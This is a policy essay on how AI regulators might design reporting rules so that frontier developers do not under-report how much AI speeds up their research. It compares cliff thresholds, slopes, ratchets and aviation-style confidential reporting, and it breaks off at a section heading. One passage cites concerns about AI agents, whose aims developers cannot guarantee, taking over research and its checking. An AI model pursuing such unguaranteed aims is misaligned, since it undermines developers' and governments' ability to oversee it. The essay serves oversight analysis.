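# Regulatory designs that weaken incentives to under-report AI capability gains

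## What developers report about AI research acceleration, and what a low report saves them

Companies that build advanced AI know more than any government about what their systems can do, and governments get much of their information from the companies' reports. A company that expects a high figure to bring new duties, delay or political attention has a reason to report a lower one. Several regulatory designs try to remove that reason by making accurate reporting in the company's interest. They include obligations that grow gradually, reports that cannot by themselves trigger an obligation or a penalty, measurement by outsiders, protection for employees who speak up, penalties for misreporting, and leniency for companies that come forward. Regulators of finance, aviation and pollution have long experience with most of these designs.

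Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their reports cover capability gains, meaning increases in what their AI systems can do, including systems they use only inside the company. A developer under-reports when it gives a regulator or the public a lower figure than its best evidence supports. It can do this most crudely by making a false statement, but also by leaving out its strongest system, reporting late, or choosing a measure that gives a low result.

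Many policy researchers now worry most about the growing ability of AI systems to do AI research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that developers are delegating research, and the checking of research, to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own) whose aims the developers cannot guarantee. They also argue that governments cannot prepare for risks they cannot see. For now, only the developers can make a good estimate of how fast this is happening.

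### A comparison with progress that did not happen

AI research acceleration is how much faster a developer makes AI progress when AI systems do part of the research than it would without them. An acceleration of 2x means that the developer makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two.

A developer can only estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, because it has no copy of itself working without AI to compare against. Controlled trials, which give AI tools to some researchers and withhold them from others, can inform part of that estimate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) include such trials among the metrics they propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and warn that trials take far more effort than most of the rest. Even a good trial covers only a set of tasks, and a company's yearly progress also depends on its computing power, which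 ideas it pursues, and how long its large training runs take. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are also insufficient. Chan and colleagues point out that most of them test software engineering and skip other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to try, and that a better score need not mean faster work inside a real organisation.

A developer's own past rate of progress can substitute for the missing comparison. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the best-known result of this kind, from an outside assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. The assessment found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

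That 1.9 is still not the acceleration as defined above, and an honest analyst could defend quite a range of figures for the acceleration. If AI caused all of the extra 0.9, the acceleration is 1.9x. If AI caused barely more than half of it, the same company without AI would have run at about 1.45 times its old rate, and the acceleration is 1.9 divided by 1.45, or about 1.3x. The 1.9 can also understate the acceleration, because the company's researchers already had AI tools before October 2025, so the old rate is not a rate without AI.

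The figure also depends on which models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, cites three estimates for Anthropic that appeared within about six weeks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor.) The first two, from documents accompanying two different models, were at least 1.5x and about 1.7x. The third was about 1.9x and included recent models that the company had not released. He writes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. A developer that left its unreleased models out of a report would therefore report a lower figure without misstating any scores.

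Asking staff seems more direct, and it gives much larger numbers. In the same assessment, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR (2026), the research nonprofit that carried out the assessment, had been sceptical of such surveys earlier in the year, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

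Even if the 12x figure is right, overall progress would not necessarily be 12 times as fast, because the slow stages of a process limit its speed. If AI speeds up half of the work twelvefold and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before, the whole takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, an acceleration of about 1.8x. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work twelvefold, the acceleration is about 5.7x. The result depends heavily on this fraction, and experts disagree widely about it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 commentary from another AI safety nonprofit, disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times what the company had observed. The commentary's guess is that researchers working about 5 times as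 fast would be enough, and it puts the requirement in the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around 8 times, as its author understands it. The same 12x from the staff survey would therefore imply an overall acceleration well above 2x under Redwood's conversion and well below 2x under Anthropic's.

### What developers publish, and what the law asks for

This makes it less surprising that developers mostly publish a different measure, how much of the research AI carries out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes in general terms how delegating development to AI is speeding up the company's work. In September 2026 Anthropic added figures from its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions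 of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and nothing it measured had reached AL5.

These shares come from a grading method that involves a good deal of discretion and that outsiders cannot easily repeat. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, chat messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude, the company's own AI model, then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the grades. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic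 concedes the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries a risk.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead gives the rate at which AI agents succeed at tasks researchers give them, grouped by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had to step in at least once. OpenAI also counted 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August. According to Pistillo and colleagues, that ratio had reached 5.7 by November.

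None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up research. AI could lead a quarter of all tasks and barely change the pace if those tasks weren't bottlenecks, or it could take over one bottleneck and change the pace a great deal. OpenAI expects that overall progress will probably lag its own metrics. The two companies' figures also can't be compared. Both companies draw on Epoch AI's work, but Anthropic publishes automation levels without success rates, and OpenAI does the reverse. Pistillo and colleagues describe disclosure across the industry as voluntary and sporadic, with each company using its own metrics. They also warn that a company-wide share can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task.

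Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at developers of this kind, and each law draws the line by its own test of computing power or revenue:

- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports and the larger ones to publish a safety framework.
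- New York's RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which the governor signed on 19 December 2025, puts safety-documentation duties on large frontier developers.
- Illinois's SB 315, from the 2025–2026 legislative session, likewise covers developers of frontier models.
- The EU AI Act of 2024 covers providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties where a model poses systemic risk, and its Code of Practice of July 2025 commits the companies that sign it to share safety reports with the EU's AI Office.

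According to Pistillo and colleagues, existing and proposed frameworks largely do not require specific information on how far AI has taken over AI research. That may change. They report that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state mandate reporting of automation levels. OpenAI has written that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. A legal duty that begins at a stated level of acceleration is still hypothetical, and the time to think about how developers would respond to one is before a legislature writes it.

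### The reporting decision

Suppose a law did set such a level. A developer above it can report accurately and take on the obligation, which might include extra testing, outside review and a delayed release. Or it can report a figure below the level, avoid all that, and run the risk of a penalty. Leaving conscience aside for the moment, the low report pays when

value of the obligation avoided > detection probability × penalty.

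The detection probability is the chance that someone discovers an under-report of a given size. The penalty is everything the developer loses if that happens, including the fine and any losses from lawsuits, cancelled contracts and a damaged reputation.

This example applies the inequality to illustrative numbers. The threshold is 2.0x, and it is a cliff-edge threshold, meaning that a large obligation begins all at once when the developer reaches it. The obligation costs the developer $500 million, and the penalty is $1 billion. If the developer understates its acceleration by an amount e, the detection probability is 5e², up to a maximum of 1. Squaring e reflects the assumption that a small understatement is hard to distinguish from ordinary measurement uncertainty, while a large one contradicts computing records, test scores and what hundreds of employees have seen.

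The probability of detection grows with the size of the understatement, so a developer that under-reports will understate by as little as it can and report just under 2.0x. If its true figure is 2.2x, the understatement e is 0.2, the detection probability is 5 × 0.2² = 20%, and the expected penalty is $200 million. The obligation would have cost $500 million, so the low report saves the developer an expected $300 million.

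| True acceleration | Understatement needed | Detection probability | Expected penalty | Gain from reporting just under 2.0x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 0.1 | 5% | $50M | $450M |
| 2.2x | 0.2 | 20% | $200M | $300M |
| 2.3x | 0.3 | 45% | $450M | $50M |
| 2.4x | 0.4 | 80% | $800M | −$300M |
| 2.5x | 0.5 | 100% | $1,000M | −$500M |

The gain from under-reporting reaches zero where 1,000 × 5e² = 500, so e² = 0.1 and e is about 0.32. Any developer whose true acceleration is between 2.00x and about 2.32x therefore gains by reporting just under 2.0x. Developers below the threshold have nothing to avoid by under-reporting, and those above about 2.32x do better to report accurately.

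If all developers acted on this incentive, none would report a figure between 2.0x and 2.32x, and unusually many would report one just below 2.0x. Economists call such a pile-up bunching and treat it as a sign that reporters are adjusting to the threshold. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could hardly distinguish bunching from chance. If it received a report of 1.99x, it would know only that the true figure might be anything up to 2.32x. The temptation to under-report is also greatest right at the threshold, where the law draws its distinction.

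The dishonest band extends √(B/(kF)) above the threshold, where B is the cost of the obligation, F is the penalty and k is the 5 in the detection rule. Halving B, doubling F or doubling k would each narrow the band from 0.32 to about 0.22. To halve the band, a legislature would have to cut B to a quarter or quadruple either F or k.

The value of k is the most doubtful assumption. Setting k at 5 assumes that the regulator catches an understatement of 0.3 almost half the time, yet the best outside estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With an estimate that imprecise, an investigator would struggle to prove that a report of 1.99x was false when the truth was 2.3x, unless internal documents revealed the understatement. If k were 1, the band would stretch from 2.0x to about 2.71x.

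Two other simplifications affect the band in opposite directions: the first widens it, and the second may make it too narrow. First, the example lets a developer keep what it saved even after discovery, which is reasonable if the saving came from an early release that nobody can undo. If discovery also brought back the $500 million obligation, the upper end of the band would fall from 2.32x to about 2.26x. Second, the example treats $500 million as a large sum, which it may not be for the biggest developers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi cites revenue of $16.8 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, which makes $500 million about 3% of one quarter's revenue. A delay to an important model could plausibly cost more, which would widen the band.

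### Reasons to report a high figure

So far the developer has had only one audience, which punishes high numbers. Real developers also address investors, who may pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, and American law requires a disclosure document, the S-1, before such a sale. thezvi reads Anthropic's S-1 as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Faster improvement also makes a supplier more attractive to customers considering a long contract, and ambitious researchers like to join the leading laboratory. Critics have accused Anthropic of "doom marketing" (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026), by which they mean advertising a product through warnings about its power. Public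 targets add some pressure to report progress. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it declared, by its own measurements, that it had one.

In the worked example, suppose that publishing the accurate figure instead of 1.99x would bring a developer $200 million in cheaper capital and new business. Under-reporting would then save only $300 million net, and the band would shrink to between 2.00x and about 2.24x. If the accurate figure were worth $500 million or more, the band would disappear, and a developer just below 2.0x might consider rounding up.

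This counterweight depends on investors and the regulator seeing the same number. A developer that files a confidential figure with the regulator can still describe its progress to investors in glowing terms, particularly the progress it expects next year. The regulator's figure can be too low even if the two accounts don't legally contradict each other, because the same data can support a high number for one audience and a modest one for the other, as the conversions from staff productivity show. The incentive to report high figures is probably strong now, while no legal duty depends on the number. I don't expect it to cancel the incentive to report low figures once one does.

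### Understatement, error and the difference between them

An incentive to understate capability gains doesn't show that any developer has done so. People often report accurately against their interest, out of honesty or professional habit, or because too many colleagues would know if they didn't. Anthropic invited the outside assessment that produced the 1.9x figure, which a company trying to hide its pace would be unlikely to do.

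Whether a developer has under-reported also depends on its best evidence, not on the true figure. Suppose two developers both report 1.9x when the true figure is 2.2x. The first had an internal estimate of 1.9x, so it was wrong but did not under-report. The second under-reported, because its internal estimate was 2.2x and it filed the lower number. The two cases look the same from outside.

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell deliberate under-reporting from innocent causes. METR saw both the public and the private version of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That finding is consistent with a deliberately low figure, but also with at least two innocent explanations. UA.News'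 *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company admitted, in an amendment to its S-1, that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. The company also withholds some material for reasons it states openly. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended its redactions to METR's work in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He said that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

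Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI, and it has produced this kind of dispute. The amended S-1 states that the company may reach the threshold soon and has not found that any current model exceeds it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the policy alongside her colleagues' findings and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Both positions could be held in good faith, because the policy's definition of the threshold leaves room for judgment and the evidence was only weeks old. To tell an error from a lie in such a case, an investigator would need the estimates that circulated inside the company before it filed and the names of the people who had read them.

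## Obligations that rise in steps or on a slope instead of at one threshold

In the worked example, a developer at 2.01x owes $500 million and a developer at 1.99x owes nothing. A graduated obligation removes that jump by growing in small steps, or continuously, with the reported level, so a slightly lower report saves only a little money. Tax systems contain both kinds of schedule, and economists have used them to compare how people respond to each.

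### Jumps and kinks in tax schedules

In economics, a notch is a jump in the amount owed, and a kink is a change in the rate at which that amount grows. Suppose an income tax takes 10% up to 100,000 and 20% above it. If the 20% applies only to the part above 100,000, the schedule has a kink, and raising income from 100,000 to 101,000 adds 200 to the tax. If the 20% applies to the whole income once it exceeds 100,000, the schedule has a notch. The same extra 1,000 then raises the tax from 10,000 to 20,200, leaving the earner worse off.

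Pakistan's income tax had notches of this second kind. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008 and found that taxpayers, especially the self-employed, bunched below the notches. But between 50% and 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners in the ranges just above a notch stayed there, even though earning less would have given them more after-tax income and more free time. Experienced filers made this mistake less often, which suggests that many people didn't understand the tax schedule.

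In 2008 Pakistan gave wage earners the option of a tax schedule with kinks, and bunching at the old notches almost vanished. Kleven and Waseem found so little bunching at the new kinks that it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the marginal tax rate rose steeply there. A small cluster remained at 500,000 rupees, above which employees also had to file their own returns, which suggests that even a paperwork duty can act as a small notch.

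Kinks do more harm when people control their own figures. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching in American data at the first kink of a tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed, and a simple model of tax evasion could explain it. *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* (Waseem) reports stronger evidence from Pakistani companies, which paid the higher of 35% of profits or 0.5% of sales. The two taxes are equal when profits are 1.43% of sales, so exaggerating costs saves a company tax only until its reported profits fall to that level. Companies bunched sharply there. The cluster moved when the government changed the rates and disappeared when it suspended the tax on sales in 2008. The kink barely changed the reward for producing more, so Waseem reads the bunching as mostly evasion.

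Frontier developers are more like these companies than like Pakistani wage earners. They calculate their own figures, and no one else reports those figures to the regulator the way an employer reports wages. They also employ lawyers and accountants who will study the schedule closely, so regulators can't count on the inattention that weakened responses in Pakistan.

### What firms do near a regulatory line

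French labour law requires firms that reach 50 employees to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and to report detailed information on their staff to the labour ministry. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, show that the number of firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees, with no similar drop in the United States. From the distribution of firm sizes, they estimate that these duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

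But a firm that declares 49 employees may have more. According to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, the peak at 49 appears in the sizes that employers declare for tax but disappears when researchers reconstruct firm size from individual social security records, so many employers had evidently declared too few people. A related policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, finds that compliance with the rules on worker consultation and profit sharing depends on the declared number of employees, not the real one. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* therefore urges caution about cost estimates that assume full compliance. Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold up when they consider ways of evading the rules, but the social security data still change the interpretation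 of the peak, because without them researchers could easily have mistaken under-reporting for a decision to stay small.

American companies near a different threshold changed the measured quantity itself, which was their public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and an outside auditor to attest to the assessment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed this duty for companies with a public float below $75 million. Compliance was expensive. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but on balance reduced the market value of small firms.

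Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared exempt companies with somewhat larger ones before and after the law, using 6,946 company-years of data. After the law, exempt companies were about 8.5 percentage points more likely to keep their float under $75 million than the comparison would predict. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The SEC tested the float once a year, at the end of the second fiscal quarter, and in that quarter these companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings.

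An AI developer could declare a lower figure, as the French employers did, or use its strongest internal model less during the months that count. If it really slowed its automated research to stay below the threshold, a legislature worried about acceleration might be satisfied. But if it cut use only briefly around a known measurement date, the regulator would get an accurate but useless number.

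### The $500 million on a slope

Now suppose the legislature spreads the $500 million evenly from 1.5x to 3.0x. The obligation starts at zero, rises by about $333 million for each unit of acceleration, and stops growing at 3.0x. A developer at 2.2x owes about $233 million.

Let s be this slope, e the understatement, F the $1 billion penalty and k the 5 in the detection rule, as before. An understatement of e saves s × e and brings an expected penalty of F × k × e². The net gain is largest where one more unit of understatement adds as much to the expected penalty as it saves:

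s = 2kFe, so e = s/(2kF) = 333/(2 × 5 × 1,000) ≈ 0.033.

A developer at 2.2x would report about 2.17x. This would save it $11.1 million, with a detection probability of about 0.6% and an expected penalty of $5.6 million. Its net gain would be about $5.6 million, compared with $300 million under a single threshold.

The slope cuts the largest understatement from 0.32 to 0.03, but it gives nearly every developer between 1.5x and 3.0x a small reason to understate. If true figures are spread evenly over that range, the average understatement is about 0.033 under either design. With a single threshold, about 21% of developers understate, by 0.16 on average, while with the slope almost all of them understate by 0.033.

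Even so, the slope has two advantages. Its errors are small and predictable, so a report of 2.17x implies a true value close to 2.2x, whereas a report of 1.99x under the cliff is far less informative. A false report also has fixed costs, since someone has to prepare and sign it and colleagues may object. If those costs came to $10 million, no developer on the slope would gain by under-reporting, while the upper end of the dishonest band at the cliff would barely move, from 2.32x to 2.31x. Fixed costs may partly explain why Pakistani wage earners ignored kinks that were, on paper, worth responding to.

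Under the slope, a developer at 1.9x owes $133 million instead of nothing, and a developer at 2.0x owes a third of what it did under the single threshold. Some duties do little good when only a third is required. For example, a thief can still steal models from a partly secured data centre. A legislature that wants complete protection at 2.0x has to start phasing in the requirements well below that level or accept a jump in what developers owe.

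### Finer rules and low estimates in banking

The calculation depends on the detection rule at very small understatements, where the rule is weakest. Suppose instead that nobody can prove an understatement smaller than 0.3, and that beyond that point the detection probability follows the old curve, shifted to 5(e − 0.3)². Most developers on the slope would then understate by about 0.33 and gain about $106 million each. At the cliff, the band of developers who understate would extend to about 2.62x, but developers outside it would still report accurately. The average understatement from 1.5x to 3.0x would therefore be larger on the slope, at about 0.30, than at the cliff, at about 0.13.

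Bank regulation provides a real example of an obligation that rises on a slope. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not immediately fall on depositors. Under the first international rules, Basel I, the requirement for a company loan hardly depended on how risky the borrower was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and the capital requirement rose with the estimate. This made the rules more sensitive to risk, but it also meant that almost any reduction in an estimate lowered the bank's capital requirement.

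Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined the result in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using data on individual loans by German banks. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under both sets of rules at the same time. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and that banks with more to gain under-reported it more. In a 2016 version of the study, the models' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new system, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they reported.

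These results count strongly against relying on a slope alone. They come from a heavily supervised industry where each borrower eventually defaults or repays. Supervisors can therefore compare banks' forecasts with results, as they do for trading losses, although loan defaults take years to accumulate. There is no such outcome for checking estimates of AI research acceleration. A bank also reports on thousands of borrowers, so a consistent bias shows up in the average, while a developer might report only one figure a year.

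The evidence doesn't favour a single threshold either. The French employers faced one, and many of them crossed it on paper. In both the French and German cases, the reporter produced the figure and the authority seldom checked it. A graduated schedule probably helps when even a small understatement carries some risk, but it can make under-reporting worse when understatement carries none.

### When today's report sets tomorrow's duty

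The discussion so far assumes that each report affects only one year's obligation. If a high figure also raises later obligations, the developer has more reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The standard example is Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the following year, so managers learned not to beat their targets by much.

Suppose the obligation in the example recurs every year and a reported level stays in force for four years even if acceleration falls. A developer that expects its acceleration to stay flat then saves four times $333 million per unit of understatement. The most profitable understatement rises from 0.03 to 0.13, and the gain from it rises sixteenfold, to about $89 million.

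The SEC's rules had a ratchet of this kind. A company that crossed the $75 million line could return to the exempt group only if its float and its revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years in a row, so one good day on the stock market could bring years of obligations. In December 2005 the SEC began letting companies return as soon as their float fell below $50 million. Gao and colleagues ended their study period then because the change might have weakened the incentive to stay small. A law on acceleration could avoid most of this problem by letting duties fall as readily as they rise.

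A locked-in level matters little to a developer whose acceleration is climbing, because next year's figure will be higher anyway. The developer has more to fear from a regulator that uses its reports to redraw the whole schedule of obligations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises policymakers to keep revising both the values and the measures behind them. This is sensible for a technology that changes so fast, but a developer may report less candidly if it knows its reports will inform the next revision. Basing revisions on the whole industry's figures would weaken that link in a large industry, but there are so few frontier developers that each one still moves the average. A legislature could instead fix the dates and rules for revisions in advance, and accept that some revisions will turn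 out badly.

Reported figures are also hard to lower later, even when no law prevents it. A developer that reports 2.4x this year will struggle to defend 1.9x next year, so one that expects to want low figures later has a reason to start reporting them early.

### The thresholds that already exist for AI

Current AI laws use single thresholds mainly to decide whom they cover. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though the provider can argue otherwise.

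These thresholds probably give the leading developers, which passed them long ago, little reason to under-report. They matter more to a smaller company that is about to cross one. Computing power and revenue are also harder to understate than AI's acceleration of research, because suppliers keep records of computing power and auditors check revenue. But neither measures that acceleration, so two companies with equal revenue and equally large models could have the same legal duties even if AI speeds up research much more at one than at the other.

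OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels for AI self-improvement in its April 2025 version. A model reaches the lower level, High, when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the upper level, Critical, when it can carry out AI research fully automatically. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must strengthen security once a model reaches High, and must stop further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

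Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, which it has since replaced, had an upper threshold close to the 2.0x of the worked example. A developer would cross it by making two years' worth of progress in one year, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. The policy then called for a higher standard of security. The threshold compared progress with a past period rather than with research done without AI, so faster growth in computing power could also have triggered it.

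A halt to development would cost a developer much more than $500 million. If it cost $5 billion and the penalty for a false report were still $1 billion, the developer would save money by under-reporting even if it were certain to be caught. Under a voluntary policy, the company that would bear the cost also decides whether it has crossed the threshold. The disagreement over whether Anthropic has already passed its current acceleration threshold shows how much judgment that decision can involve.

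Anthropic and OpenAI have both sometimes applied protections before concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI took a similar step over biological risks with ChatGPT agent that July. A developer gains by not looking very hard if a duty starts only after proof that a model has crossed the threshold. Starting the duty when the developer can't rule this out means it has to produce good evidence to be released.

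A law could apply the same idea to acceleration by basing a developer's duties on the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range. If the outside estimate of Anthropic's speed-up were accepted as a measure of acceleration, Anthropic would have the duties for 2.8x, the top of the range, until better measurement narrowed the range. This would give developers a reason to measure carefully, but also a reason to claim more precision than they have, so someone else would need to check the range as well as the central figure.

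IFP, an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that policymakers set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks. When a developer exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI capabilities. IFP leaves the levels to further analysis. Making the whole shift at once on crossing a threshold would be expensive for a developer, but computing power is easy to divide, so the share it had to move could rise gradually as its AI research accelerated.

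### A ladder of duties, and how fast a developer climbs it

Many duties don't divide so easily, so separate steps are more practical than a smooth slope. The following sketch splits the same $500 million into four steps. The costs are illustrative, and each dishonest band uses the detection rule and penalty from the base case.

| Level reached | Duty added | Added cost | Band in which under-reporting pays |
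|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Quarterly reports that include unreleased models | $25M | 1.50x to 1.57x |
| 2.0x | Human approval before AI-designed changes enter a major training run | $75M | 2.00x to 2.12x |
| 2.5x | Stronger security for models and research code | $150M | 2.50x to 2.67x |
| 3.0x | Outside testing before a new model is used inside the company | $250M | 3.00x to 3.22x |

The most that a developer can gain by under-reporting to stay below one step is now $250 million, and at 2.0x it is only $75 million. The cheapest duty, more frequent and more complete reports, comes first because it makes later understatements easier to detect. If the reports doubled k to 10, the band above 2.5x would shrink from 0.17 to 0.12 and the one above 3.0x from 0.22 to 0.16. But a developer just over 1.5x would then have an extra reason to report a level below 1.5x, since doing so would avoid the scrutiny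 as well as the cost of the duty. It would be safer to require the reports from every frontier developer, whatever its level.

Stepped obligations spread the burden only if the developer spends some time on each step. Suppose acceleration rises by 0.25x a month. The developer goes from 1.5x to 3.0x in six months, and under yearly reporting all four duties can take effect at once. Stronger security may take longer than six months to build, so the company might have to delay a model until everything is in place, and the delay could cost more than the duties.

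In theory, the developer still can't hide the whole increase, because it would certainly be caught if it reported 1.5x when the true figure was 3.0x. Reporting an old figure is much easier. At this pace, a two-month-old figure is too low by 0.5, enough to miss an entire step, even though it was accurate when measured. If acceleration rose by 0.5 a year instead, the figure would be too low by only about 0.08.

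It is uncertain how fast acceleration itself is rising, but related measures, such as Anthropic's automation levels and OpenAI's ratio of agent to human workdays, rose steeply within months in 2026. Estimates based on benchmark trends need many months of data, so even an honest figure may be out of date by the time a developer files it.

Several rules could keep the steps apart for longer. The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will meet it, and a law on acceleration could likewise require a forecast. Developers could report whenever their internal estimate moves by 0.25, in addition to filing quarterly reports. The regulator could choose the measurement date without notice, which would make it harder to time bad news as the American companies did when they chose which quarter to release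 it in. Each step could also require preparation for the next, so that a developer at 2.0x would already be building the security it needs at 2.5x.

However, preparing for a duty in advance moves some of its cost to a lower step. If the 2.0x step included most of the $150 million for the security upgrade, the amount at stake there would rise from $75 million towards $225 million, and the dishonest band would widen from 0.12 to as much as 0.21. The faster a regulator expects acceleration to rise, the more of each duty it has to move to lower steps, and the closer the design comes to a single threshold at the lowest step.

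## Reports that cannot trigger obligations or penalties

A slope weakens the disincentive to report a high figure, and decoupled reporting tries to remove it. Under decoupled reporting, the content of a report cannot by itself trigger an obligation or a penalty for whoever files it. The government gives up one use of the information in the hope that it will be more accurate. Whether that works depends on who receives the report, who else may see it, what they may use it for, and what stops a later government from changing the rules. American aviation has run a system of this kind for fifty years.

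### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident at United Airlines two months earlier had foreshadowed the accident, but United had shared the information only within the company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces American aviation safety rules. In 1975 it started its own incident reporting programme and promised to waive discipline for most people who reported promptly. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, recounts that most aviation organisations still opposed it. They had taken part in an earlier FAA study of near collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* also describes misgivings about an enforcement agency collecting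 such sensitive reports. The FAA has since acknowledged, in a statement quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, that its enforcement role would have discouraged trust in the programme. It therefore asked NASA, which cannot discipline pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

A report now goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of an incident or a hazard.
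2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. As FAA's *Business Rules* explains, NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board.
3. If someone needs to fix a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to the organisation responsible.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify the account.
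5. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing.
6. NASA adds selected reports, fewer than 20% of the total, to a public database and destroys the originals.

A federal regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using the reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA also may not ask NASA for reporters' identities, and NASA may not release them.

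Reporters can also get a waiver of sanctions for violations that the FAA discovers in some other way. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported it within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The waiver rewards people for filing, but the ban on use is what separates their reports from enforcement.

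NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, and more than two million from 1976 through 2023. The waiver can't explain all of them, since about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules, according to AOPA, the pilots' association.

### Why the number of reports is a poor measure of safety

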